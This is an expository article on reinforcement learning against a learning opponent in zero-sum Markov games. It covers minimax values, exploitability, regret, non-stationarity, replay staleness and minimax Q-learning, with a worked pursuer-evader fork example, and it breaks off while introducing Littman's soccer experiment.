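# Reinforcement learning against an opponent who also learns: non-stationarity and exploitation in zero-sum games

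## Zero-sum games, policies and exploitability

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Most of the basic theory concerns one agent in surroundings that follow fixed rules. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, two-player poker or a chase, the surroundings include a second agent whose reward is the negative of the first's. If the second agent is also learning, what the first has learned goes out of date, because a move that used to work fails once the opponent finds the reply. Researchers call this non-stationarity. A related problem is exploitation, where one agent gains from a flaw in the other's play or way of learning. The vocabulary for both problems comes from the theory of single-agent decisions and from game theory.

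### From one agent to two

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The model multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. The value function of a policy $x$ is the expected discounted total from a given state onwards:

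$$V^{x}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The model also assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay constant over time, as Wong, Bäck and colleagues point out in their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This assumption fails when the opponent is also learning.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the two-player counterpart of the Markov decision process. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a basis for learning agents, arguing that a Markov decision process can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a zero-sum Markov game, both players see the state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions $a$ and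 $b$. The state and actions determine the reward $r(s,a,b)$, which the learner gains and the opponent loses, and the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ of the next state.

If the learner follows policy $x$ and the opponent follows policy $y$, the value function $V^{x,y}(s)$ depends on both, so $x$ has no single value of its own. The same policy may beat one opponent heavily and lose heavily to another. Littman follows game theory in judging each policy by its value against the opponent that does best against it.

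That worst opponent plays a best response: a policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other side. Finding one is easier than it sounds, provided the other side stands still. If $y$ is fixed, the learner can average the opponent out,

$$P^{y}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

and do the same with the reward. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, and any single-agent algorithm can search it.

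The minimax value is the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$V^*(s)=\max_x\min_y V^{x,y}(s).$$

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in one-move games the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so long as players may randomise. The same holds for zero-sum Markov games, as Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, set out. A pair of policies $(x^*,y^*)$ that attains this value is a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither side gains by deviating alone:

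$$V^{x,y^*}(s)\le V^{x^*,y^*}(s)\le V^{x^*,y}(s)\quad\text{for all } x, y, s.$$

A game can have several equilibria, but in the zero-sum case they all have the same value. At least one of them is stationary, meaning that each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

Shapley's result rests on an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states after it:

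$$V^*(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

where "val" stands for the minimax value of the one-move game whose payoffs are the numbers in brackets. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), lays out the proof. Shapley used no discount factor. Instead, every move carried at least some minimum chance of ending the game. Take any two guesses at the values and put both through the right-hand side: the largest difference between them shrinks by a constant factor below one. Repeating the step therefore drives every starting guess to the same answer. The two versions of the model are close relatives, since one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues after the current move.

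### The fork game

For example, an evader reaches a fork and runs left or right, and at the same moment a pursuer chooses which branch to guard. The numbers are the probabilities of capture, which the pursuer wants high and the evader wants low.

| | Evader runs left | Evader runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer guards left | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Pursuer guards right | 0.4 | 0.8 |

This is a matrix game, a Markov game with one state and one move. Suppose first that neither side randomises. A pursuer who always guards right guarantees a capture probability of at least 0.4, because an evader who knows this will run left. Always guarding left guarantees only 0.2. An evader who always runs right keeps the capture probability to at most 0.8, and one who always runs left keeps it to at most 0.9. So the best guarantees are 0.4 for the pursuer and 0.8 for the evader, and neither side can guarantee a better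 result within that gap.

Randomising closes this gap. If the pursuer guards left with probability $p$, it captures the evader with probability $0.9p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.5p$ when the evader runs left, and $0.2p+0.8(1-p)=0.8-0.6p$ when the evader runs right. The evader will pick the direction with the lower capture probability. The first expression rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, which gives $1.1p=0.4$, or $p=4/11\approx 0.364$. With this $p$, the pursuer guarantees a capture probability of $0.4+0.5\times 4/11\approx 0.582$.

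The same calculation works for the evader. If the evader runs left with probability $q$, the probability of capture is $0.2+0.7q$ against a left guard and $0.8-0.4q$ against a right guard. These are equal at $q=6/11\approx 0.545$, where both are again about 0.582. The two players' guarantees coincide, as the minimax theorem requires, so the value of the game is about 0.582 and its equilibrium is $(4/11,\,6/11)$.

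The pursuer's best capture rate, 0.9, comes from guarding left, yet at equilibrium it guards left barely a third of the time. This is because a wrong guess on the left, where the capture rate is only 0.2, lowers the rate more than a wrong guess on the right. Each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between its two moves, so neither can exploit the other. Games with more actions need a linear program, which finds the largest $v$ such that some mixture of the learner's actions earns at least $v$ against every action of the opponent.

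### Exploitability and the duality gap

Suppose the pursuer, perhaps because the left branch has served it well, guards left with probability 0.6. Capture has probability 0.7 if the evader runs left but only 0.44 if it runs right, so an evader who knows the policy always runs right. The shortfall from the value, $0.582-0.44\approx 0.142$, is the pursuer's exploitability: how far below the minimax value a policy falls against its worst-case opponent. For each side,

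$$e(x)=V^*-\min_{y'}V^{x,y'},\qquad e(y)=\max_{x'}V^{x',y}-V^*.$$

Exploitability measures only the worst case. Against an evader who runs left 70% of the time, the flawed pursuer makes a capture with probability 0.622, which is higher than the 0.582 that equilibrium play achieves against any evader who runs left or right.

The duality gap adds the two exploitabilities together:

$$\operatorname{Gap}(x,y)=e(x)+e(y)=\max_{x'}V^{x',y}-\min_{y'}V^{x,y'}.$$

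The value $V^*$ cancels, which is useful because it is unknown in most games of interest. *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that in matrix games the two best-response payoffs also bound the value from below and above. For example, suppose the flawed pursuer is paired with an evader who runs left half the time. The best reply to this evader is to guard right, which gives a capture probability of 0.6. The value must therefore lie between 0.44 and 0.6, and the gap is 0.16, of which 0.142 is the pursuer's exploitability and 0.018 the evader's. In a Markov game the gap can differ from state to state, and *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) takes the largest gap over all starting states. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

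Published figures for exploitability can differ by a factor of two for the same pair of policies. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software library for games, calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "exploitability" for the full sum. The pair above would score 0.08 under the first convention and 0.16 under the second, and neither number is the exploitability of the pursuer or of the evader. Half the sum equals one policy's exploitability when a single policy plays both seats of a symmetric game. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) relies on this when it reports half of NashConv for poker. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which re-ran published algorithms, had to choose one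 definition because the original papers used both.

The reliability of an exploitability figure also depends on the size of the game. Caen and colleagues use Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with 936 distinct decision situations, which is small enough for a program to compute best responses exactly. In larger games, researchers have to estimate exploitability by training an attacker against the policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) freezes the policy under test, trains ten attackers against it with a standard single-agent algorithm, and reports the result of the most successful one. This result is only a lower bound, since another attacker might do better. A low score can mean that the policy is hard to exploit or that the search failed to find a strong attacker, so *NashDreamer* flags any result in which the attacker earns less than the tested policies earn against each other.

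### External regret

Exploitability grades a policy that has stopped changing. A learner's record over many rounds needs a different measure, and the usual one is external regret: the reward lost compared with the best single fixed policy in hindsight, holding the opponent's play as it was. If the players use policies $x_k$ and $y_k$ in round $k$, then after $K$ rounds

$$\operatorname{Reg}_K=\max_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{x,y_k}-V^{x_k,y_k}\big).$$

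If the evader goes left in 70 of 100 runs of the fork game, a pursuer at equilibrium expects 58.2 captures. Always guarding left would have given an expected $0.9\times 70+0.2\times 30=69$, so the pursuer's regret is 10.8, even though its expected payoff never fell below the value of the game. Low external regret is a stricter requirement than safety because the learner must also exploit a predictable opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin therefore prefer it to a weaker kind of regret that compares the learner only with the equilibrium value.

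However, this comparison unrealistically assumes that the evader does not react when the pursuer guards left a hundred times in a row. A real evader would start running right, and if it did so from the start, the pursuer would make about 20 captures instead of 69. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls external regret inadequate against adaptive opponents for this reason.

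Even so, it has a very useful link to equilibrium. Let both players of a matrix game keep records, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the policies they used. The learner's average regret is its best-response payoff against $\bar y$ minus what it actually earned per round. The opponent's is what it actually lost per round minus the least it could have lost against $\bar x$. Add the two and the actual payoffs cancel, since one side's gain was the other's loss:

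$$\frac{\operatorname{Reg}^{\text{learner}}_K+\operatorname{Reg}^{\text{opponent}}_K}{K}=\operatorname{Gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

If each side's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the average policies are within $2\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. Fu and colleagues give the same bound for poker-like games. The bound applies to the average policies, and the policies in use at the end of training may be far from them. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to Markov games, because it requires the payoff to be linear in each player's policy, and the value function of a Markov game is not linear in general.

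### Opposed rewards, hidden moves and control of the opponent

All these guarantees depend on strictly opposed rewards. The fork game qualifies if the pursuer scores 1 for a capture and the evader 1 for an escape, because the total is always 1 and a constant-sum game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Many contests that look opposed don't meet this condition. Suppose that when both agents go left they tend to crash, which lowers each agent's expected score by 0.3. The pursuer still wants the capture and the evader still wants to escape, but now both also want to avoid the crash. In the new equilibrium the pursuer guards left with probability 2/7 and averages 0.5, but that policy no longer guarantees 0.5. An evader willing to risk the crash can run left every time and hold the pursuer to 0.457. To guarantee 0.5 the pursuer would have to guard left half the time, whereas in a zero-sum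 game its equilibrium policy would already give it the best guarantee.

What the players can see matters just as much. In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because the opponent's cards are hidden. Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information. Lanctot and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors as a game in which one player writes down a move and lays the paper face down before the other chooses. In the fork game, the value drops to 0.4 if the evader sees which branch the pursuer guards, and rises to 0.8 if the pursuer sees where the evader runs. Neither side then needs to randomise, because random play protects against being second-guessed and is useful only when there is a current move to hide. Littman notes that games with alternating turns, such as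 backgammon, always have an optimal policy without randomness.

The last distinction is who controls the other agent. In self-play, a designer trains an agent against itself or against stored earlier versions of itself (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The designer chooses both learning rules, can stop both at will, and wants a good pair of policies at the end, so the duality gap is the natural score. When the designer does not control the opponent, only the learner's own rewards during play count, and regret is the usual score. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers opponents that may follow any policy, including one that reacts to the whole history of play.

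Liu and colleagues also separate the case in which the learner sees the opponent's actions from the harder case in which it does not. If the pursuer at the fork guards left and the evader escapes, the evader may have run right, where escape has probability 0.8, or left, where it has probability 0.1. A pursuer that learns only that the evader escaped has to estimate the evader's habits from outcomes that either choice could have produced.

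## How an opponent's learning changes the value function

A pursuer that guards left with a fixed probability of 0.2 is, for an evader at the fork, equivalent to a gate that swings left one time in five. The evader can learn how often each branch ends in capture and take the safer one without knowing that a second player exists. Once the pursuer starts to learn, it changes how often it guards each branch, so the capture rates the evader measured earlier are out of date.

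### The problem that an opponent's policy creates

Against a fixed opponent policy $y$, as described earlier, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the averaged transition probabilities $P^y(s'\mid s,a)$. Its rewards are averages too:

$$r^{y}(s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

When the pursuer guards left with probability 0.2, running left ends in capture with probability $0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.4=0.5$, and running right with probability $0.2\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.8=0.68$. In a game with many states the learner also needs to know what comes after its move. Its action value $Q^{x,y}(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its own policy $x$ from then on:

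$$Q^{x,y}(s,a)=r^{y}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{y}(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{x,y}(s').$$

The rules of the game, $r$ and $P$, never change. But both averages depend on $y$, so a new opponent policy gives the learner new rewards and transitions, and therefore a new decision problem. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) calls this decision problem the player's induced MDP and defines a separate one for every episode of play.

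*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that single-agent algorithms suffice against an opponent that randomises but does not learn. Such an opponent's actions make outcomes noisy but do not change their averages.

A change in the opponent's policy can also make value estimates wrong in states far from where the change happens. Suppose a chase runs through two forks in a row and the pursuer changes its behavior only at the second. The evader's values at the first fork change too, because each branch there leads to a fork that is now safer or more dangerous. An evader that watched only how the pursuer plays the first fork couldn't tell why its estimates had become wrong.

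### How far the values can move

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent changes its policy from $y$ to $y'$. The usual measure of this change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If a pursuer's probability of guarding left goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the distance is 0.4. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance at any state, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any of the learner's action values when the learner's own policy stays the same.

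Write $f(b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{x,y'}(s')$ for what the learner can expect if the opponent's next action is $b$. Subtracting the old action value from the new one gives

$$Q^{x,y'}(s,a)-Q^{x,y}(s,a)=\sum_b\big[y'(b\mid s)-y(b\mid s)\big]f(b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{y}(s'\mid s,a)\big[V^{x,y'}(s')-V^{x,y}(s')\big].$$

The sum over $b$ is the effect of the opponent's changed behaviour on this move. Since $f(b)$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible discounted total, shifting a probability of $\varepsilon$ between actions changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The sum over $s'$ is the effect on all later moves. Each $V$ is an average of action values under the learner's unchanged policy, so this part is at most $\gamma D$. Together,

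$$D\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D\le\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same bound holds for the values of best play against each opponent policy, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, action values can move by 5 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 10, and real shifts can come fairly close to that. For example, suppose an evader earns 1 for every step of a chase, and the pursuer has one move that would end it. The chase is worth 10 to the evader as long as the pursuer never uses that move. If the pursuer starts using it 5% of the time, the value drops to about 6.9, the solution of $V=1+0.9\times 0.95\,V$.

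The denominator is squared because the opponent can change its move at every step, and each changed move can affect the rest of the game. If the opponent's actions affected only rewards and never the next state, each changed move would change the return by at most 1, and the bound would shrink to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.5 in the example. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) includes this dependence in its bound by multiplying the squared term by the greatest influence that one player's action has on the next state. That bound applies to an action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. For games that last exactly $H$ steps, Yorulmaz and colleagues work backwards from the last step and find that action values change by at most $2H^2\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the sum of the changes in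 all players' policies, including the learner's, with each change measured as twice its total variation distance.

When the opponent's policy changes, the difference in value between two similar policies changes less than the values themselves. In the fork game, the evader's gain from moving a probability of 0.1 from one branch to the other changes by only $1.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.011$ when the pursuer moves its guard probability by 0.1. *High-Probability Nash Regret* proves that in general this change is at most a constant times the product of the two players' moves. So if both players take small steps, neither changes the other's comparisons much within a single update.

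### Gradual values, sudden best responses

The value of each action changes in proportion to the change in the opponent's strategy, but the best response can switch completely. If the pursuer guards left with probability 0.36, the evader should always run left, where the capture rate is 0.58, compared with 0.584 on the right. At 0.37, it should always run right, where the rate is 0.578, compared with 0.585 on the left. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem. Near the switching point, the wrong choice barely raises the capture rate, so switching late matters only if the opponent's strategy keeps changing.

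If the pursuer's probability of guarding left jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the evader's probability of capture rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when it runs left and falls from 0.68 to 0.44 when it runs right. Running left was the better choice before the change, but an evader that keeps doing so is now captured with a probability 0.26 higher than if it ran right.

How long that lasts depends on what the evader can observe. Suppose it keeps an estimate for each branch and moves it a tenth of the way towards the outcome at each update. For simplicity, assume each outcome equals its expected value. If the evader sees where the pursuer stood and can work out what would have happened on the other branch, it can update both estimates. After $n$ updates they are $0.7-0.2\times 0.9^n$ for the left and $0.44+0.24\times 0.9^n$ for the right, and they cross after about 5 updates. If it updates only the branch it took,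 the estimate for the right stays at 0.68, and the estimate for the left needs about 22 updates to exceed it. The delay then leads to roughly 5.7 extra captures, compared with 1.3 when the evader updates both estimates.

A smaller change by the pursuer can be worse for the evader. If the guard probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the true capture rates become 0.65 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The evader's estimate for the left rises to 0.65 and stops there, below its outdated estimate of 0.68 for the right, so it never tries the right again. Some deliberate exploration would reveal that the right is now safer.

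Chance helps too, because each actual run ends in capture or escape rather than an average outcome. One capture raises an estimate of 0.65 to 0.685, enough to make the evader go right. But chance also causes false alarms. Against the original pursuer, five captures in a row would raise the left estimate from 0.5 to above 0.68, and this has a 1 in 32 chance of happening in any five runs. With a step size of 0.3, the evader would react to the jump to 0.6 in 7 updates instead of 22, but two unlucky captures would be enough to mislead it.

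### Why the convergence proof for Q-learning fails

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, applies this kind of update to games and tasks with many states. After action $a$ takes the learner from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it sets

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. In a Markov decision process that stays the same, the estimates converge to the optimal action values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof treats every update as a noisy sample of one equation with one solution. Shrinking steps average out the noise, and discounting pulls the estimates towards the solution. Against an opponent who learns, successive updates sample different equations with different solutions, and there is no single answer for the estimates to approach. As Hernandez-Leal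 and colleagues note, Q-learning then loses its guarantee.

The shrinking step size that the proof requires also makes the evader slow to adjust when the pursuer changes. Suppose the evader uses $\alpha=1/n$ on its $n$th run down a branch, so its estimate is the average result of all its runs there. After 1,000 runs to the left against the original pursuer, the average is 0.5. When the pursuer moves to 0.6, the evader needs another 9,000 runs before that average passes 0.68. A constant step of 0.1 cuts this to 22 runs, but the estimates then never stop fluctuating, even against an opponent who has stopped changing.

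If the opponent's policy eventually converged, later updates would all sample nearly the same problem, and the argument could be repaired. But whether the policy converges depends on the learner, and simple learners tend to cycle, each repeatedly adjusting to the other's changes.

Another solution is for the players to agree to keep their policies fixed while they gather data. In one algorithm from *High-Probability Nash Regret*, no player changes its policy until play has visited each state a set number of times, and then all players update together. Each estimate therefore describes a single problem, induced by the other players' fixed policies, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number of visits. However, the guarantee is for games in which the players' interests nearly align, and an opponent with opposed interests may have no reason to keep its policy fixed.

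### Why stored experience goes stale

Modern agents usually keep their action values in a neural network and train it on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent samples repeatedly. In a fixed environment, this greatly reduces the data needed, since old steps reflect the rules as well as new ones do. Against a learning opponent, each stored step is a sample from $P^y$ and $r^y$ for whatever $y$ the opponent was using at the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this makes replay more dangerous with several learners. If the evader's buffer holds 1,000 runs to the left from before the pursuer's change and 200 from after it, the expected capture rate in the buffer is 0.53, while the true rate is now 0.7.

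A learner can discard old data when its opponent changes, but age can be a poor guide to which data are stale because the opponent may return to old habits. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a buffer of up to a million steps with one limited to the newest 10,000, for a single agent whose environment changes. It also measures how well age identifies stale data by the probability that a random stale step is older than a random fresh one. A score of 1 means that age separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose the pursuer guards left with probability 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.2 again, for equal periods. The oldest third of the data is fresh and the middle third is stale, so the score is 0.5 and discarding the oldest data removes good samples first.

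A learner can also reweight old data. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a correction by Foerster and others that uses importance sampling, which weights each stored step by the ratio of its probability under current policies to its probability under the old ones. After the pursuer's probability of guarding left rises from 0.2 to 0.6, old runs in which it guarded left count three times and those in which it guarded right count half. The reweighted capture rate for running left is the correct value, $0.2\times 3\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.5\times 0.4=0.7$. Combined with Q-learning, the method did significantly better on a task in the video game StarCraft. It requires the opponent's old and new action probabilities. A designer has these in self-play, but an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent does not. The textbook describes a cruder method that stores a "fingerprint" with each step, such as the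 training iteration or exploration rate, and feeds it to the network so that the network can partly distinguish steps from different periods.

Another approach is to record the opponent's action $b$ as well. The record stays valid as the opponent learns, because $r(s,a,b)$ and $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ never change. Many systems therefore train with a centralised critic, a value network that takes both players' actions as input during training. The critic's targets still move as the opponent learns, because the value of the next state depends on what the opponent will do there. Papoudakis and colleagues say that each agent perceives the environment as stationary under this kind of training, but this is true only of the next reward and the next state.

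### Drifting environments and responsive opponents

The analysis so far would also apply if the opponent's policy changed for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive non-stationarity, which has outside causes, from active non-stationarity, which the agent's own past actions cause. Its example is a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and slightly reduces the next day's reward for both. A method that assumes passive change keeps choosing to run, because running has the higher reward each day even as both rewards fall. If each day of running cut all later rewards by 2%, a robot that always ran would have a lower total reward after 25 days than one that always walked.

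Hernandez-Leal and colleagues represent an opponent as a function that maps its history of observations to a policy. When that history includes the learner's moves, each move also helps determine which policy the learner will face later. The induced decision problem leaves this effect out.

Suppose the pursuer always guards the branch that the evader used last time. If the evader assumes that the guarded branch changes independently of its own moves, and avoids whichever branch the pursuer guarded last, it runs left twice, then right twice, and repeats. The pursuer guards the correct branch half the time, and the average capture rate is $(0.9+0.2+0.8+0.4)/4=0.575$. An evader that accounts for the pursuer's rule can alternate branches. The pursuer is then always on the wrong branch, and the capture rate drops to 0.3.

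Such effects are hard to learn from past data. If a robot mostly ran, its records show the rewards for walking falling too, because running wore out the motors. A forecast fitted to those records would predict that walking keeps getting worse even if the robot stops running. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, instead estimates how a policy's performance would have changed if the robot had been following that policy. It assumes that the way changes happen is itself fixed. An opponent with a fixed learning rule may roughly satisfy this assumption, but one that switches rules does not. Chandak and colleagues treat games as a separate field.

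### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms by how they deal with a changing opponent, in order of increasing sophistication.

| Response | Assumption about the opponent | Example | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Its policy is fixed | Q-learning | The opponent changes after the learner has settled |
| Forget | Its recent play is the best guide | WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its learning rate as the opponent adapts | Its convergence guarantee lapses if the opponent uses a different algorithm |
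| Respond to target opponents | It belongs to a known class | Minimax Q-learning, for an opponent that minimises the learner's reward | The opponent falls outside the class |
| Learn opponent models | It switches now and then between fixed policies | RL-CD, which detects a switch and changes models | The opponent reasons about the learner |
| Theory of mind | It is modelling the learner | Best responses to best responses, over several levels | Someone must supply the starting policies, and the computation is expensive |

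The survey also separates opponents that never adapt, those that change by a limited amount between rounds, and those that may change abruptly. This distinction matters most for learners that ignore the opponent, which are at the bottom of the survey's list but for which later theory is more encouraging. In *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) observe that the variation in a learner's decision problem depends on the path length of the other agents' policies, meaning the total distance those policies move. Their algorithm keeps its own path short, so agents that all use it give one another a slowly changing environment without communicating. When agents affect one another's losses but not the transitions, and each sees its exact action values, regret over $T$ episodes grows only like $\log T$. The paper also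 gives a rate of about $T^{3/4}$ when transitions depend on everyone's actions. That rate is somewhat uncertain, because Yorulmaz and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Erez and others as achieving sublinear regret only in the easier case.

Yorulmaz and colleagues' algorithm allows the transitions to depend on all players. It uses smaller step sizes for decisions early in an episode and larger ones for later decisions, because early decisions determine which states come up afterwards. Average regret falls as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, which is very slow in long games. With ten steps per episode, halving the regret takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. These results also require every player to run the same algorithm. Erez and colleagues note that most known results against arbitrary opponents are negative.

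Discarding old replay data helps an agent after a lasting change but hurts it when the opponent returns to an earlier policy. The walking robot example shows that an agent can track changes perfectly and still act poorly when its own actions cause those changes.

*Vairiational Stochastic Games* (2025) bounds the error in the learner's values when it uses a learned opponent model. The bound grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the opponent's true policy. It has the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ as the derivation above, which leads to a similar conclusion if $y'$ stands for the model and $y$ for the opponent. With $\gamma=0.9$, a model that is wrong by 0.05 in total variation can put action values off by as much as 5 out of 10, so a model that predicts the next move well may still be a poor basis for long-term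 plans.

None of this later work tests theory of mind, and the survey itself offers little evidence on it. Five of the seven entries the survey lists under that heading assume an opponent whose strategy never changes.

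## Learning values that hold against any opponent

An action value that averages over the opponent's behaviour goes out of date when that behaviour changes. The minimax value depends only on the rules of the game and a worst case over all opponent policies, so a learner that estimates it has a fixed target however often the opponent adapts. Minimax Q-learning, an algorithm in Littman's 1994 paper on Markov games, estimates the minimax value.

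### The table and its update

The learner keeps a table $Q(s,a,b)$ with one entry for each state and each pair of actions. An entry estimates the learner's expected total reward if it plays $a$ while the opponent plays $b$ and both sides play optimally afterwards. When play moves from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner updates the entry for the two actions just played:

$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\operatorname{val}Q(s')\big],\qquad \operatorname{val}Q(s')=\max_x\min_b\sum_a x(a)\,Q(s',a,b).$$

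Ordinary Q-learning takes the largest entry at the next state. Minimax Q-learning treats the entries at $s'$ as the payoffs of a one-move game and takes the minimax value of that game. A small linear program finds it:

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(a)\,Q(s',a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\quad \sum_a x(a)=1,\quad x(a)\ge 0.$$

The solution contains the value $v$ and the mixture $x$ that the learner should play in that state. Littman's version stores both for every state, so at each step it solves only one program, for the state whose entry has just changed.

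The opponent's policy $y$ does not appear in the update. This policy affects how often each entry receives a new sample, but the samples for a given entry always come from the same $r(s,a,b)$ and $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$.

The update converges because taking the minimax value never enlarges an error. Suppose two payoff tables differ by at most $d$ in every entry. A mixture that guarantees $v$ in the first table guarantees at least $v-d$ in the second, since each of its payoffs is an average of entries. The best guarantees in the two tables therefore differ by at most $d$ as well. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, build their analysis on this fact. Now let $H$ replace every entry by its expected target:

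$$(HQ)(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\operatorname{val}Q(s').$$

If $H$ acts on two different tables, the rewards cancel and the discount factor shrinks what is left:

$$\max|HQ_1-HQ_2|\le\gamma\max|Q_1-Q_2|.$$

This is Shapley's argument applied to pairs of actions. With $\gamma=0.9$, 22 full passes over the table cut the largest error to a tenth of its initial value.

A learner that doesn't know the rules sees noisy samples instead of expected targets. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, proved that its estimates still converge to the correct values with probability one. The learner must update every combination of state and actions infinitely often, and its step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as step sizes of $1/n$ do. The theorem covers any way of summarising the next state's values that never enlarges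 the difference between two tables of values. This includes the maximum, the mean and the minimax value, but not an average whose weights grow exponentially with the values.

The requirement to update every value is harder to meet than in the single-agent case, because a learner can randomise its own actions but can't make the opponent try all of theirs.

### Four entries at the fork

The fork game has no next state, so each entry in the evader's table is the capture rate for one pair of choices. The evader picks the mixture of branches with the lowest worst-case capture rate. Suppose it tries each branch half the time while learning, and the pursuer guards left with probability 0.2. In 1,000 runs, each entry for a left guard gets about 100 samples and each entry for a right guard about 400. If the pursuer then starts guarding left with probability 0.6, the next 1,000 runs add about 300 samples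 to each left-guard entry and about 200 to each right-guard entry. The entries still approach the same values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the solution is still to run left with probability 6/11, for a capture probability of about 0.582.

An evader that uses ordinary Q-learning and has settled on the left faces a capture probability of 0.7 after the pursuer's change, until its estimates adjust. The minimax evader faces 0.582 both before and after the change, but a best response would have lowered the probability to 0.5 before it and 0.44 after it.

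If every entry in the table is within $d$ of the truth, the resulting policy has an exploitability of at most $2d$. The policy's true worst case may be up to $d$ worse than the table shows, and the table's value may be off by up to another $d$. With errors of 0.05, the pursuer can catch the evader with probability at most 0.682.

Missing samples are more dangerous. Suppose all four entries start at 0.5 and the pursuer always guards right. The two entries for a left guard never change, so the table gives running left a worst case of 0.5. If the evader settles on running left, a pursuer that switches to guarding left will catch it 90% of the time.

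### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves one square or stands still, and the two moves take effect in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the player standing there gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. A clever defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely, so an attacker has to randomise to be sure of an opening.

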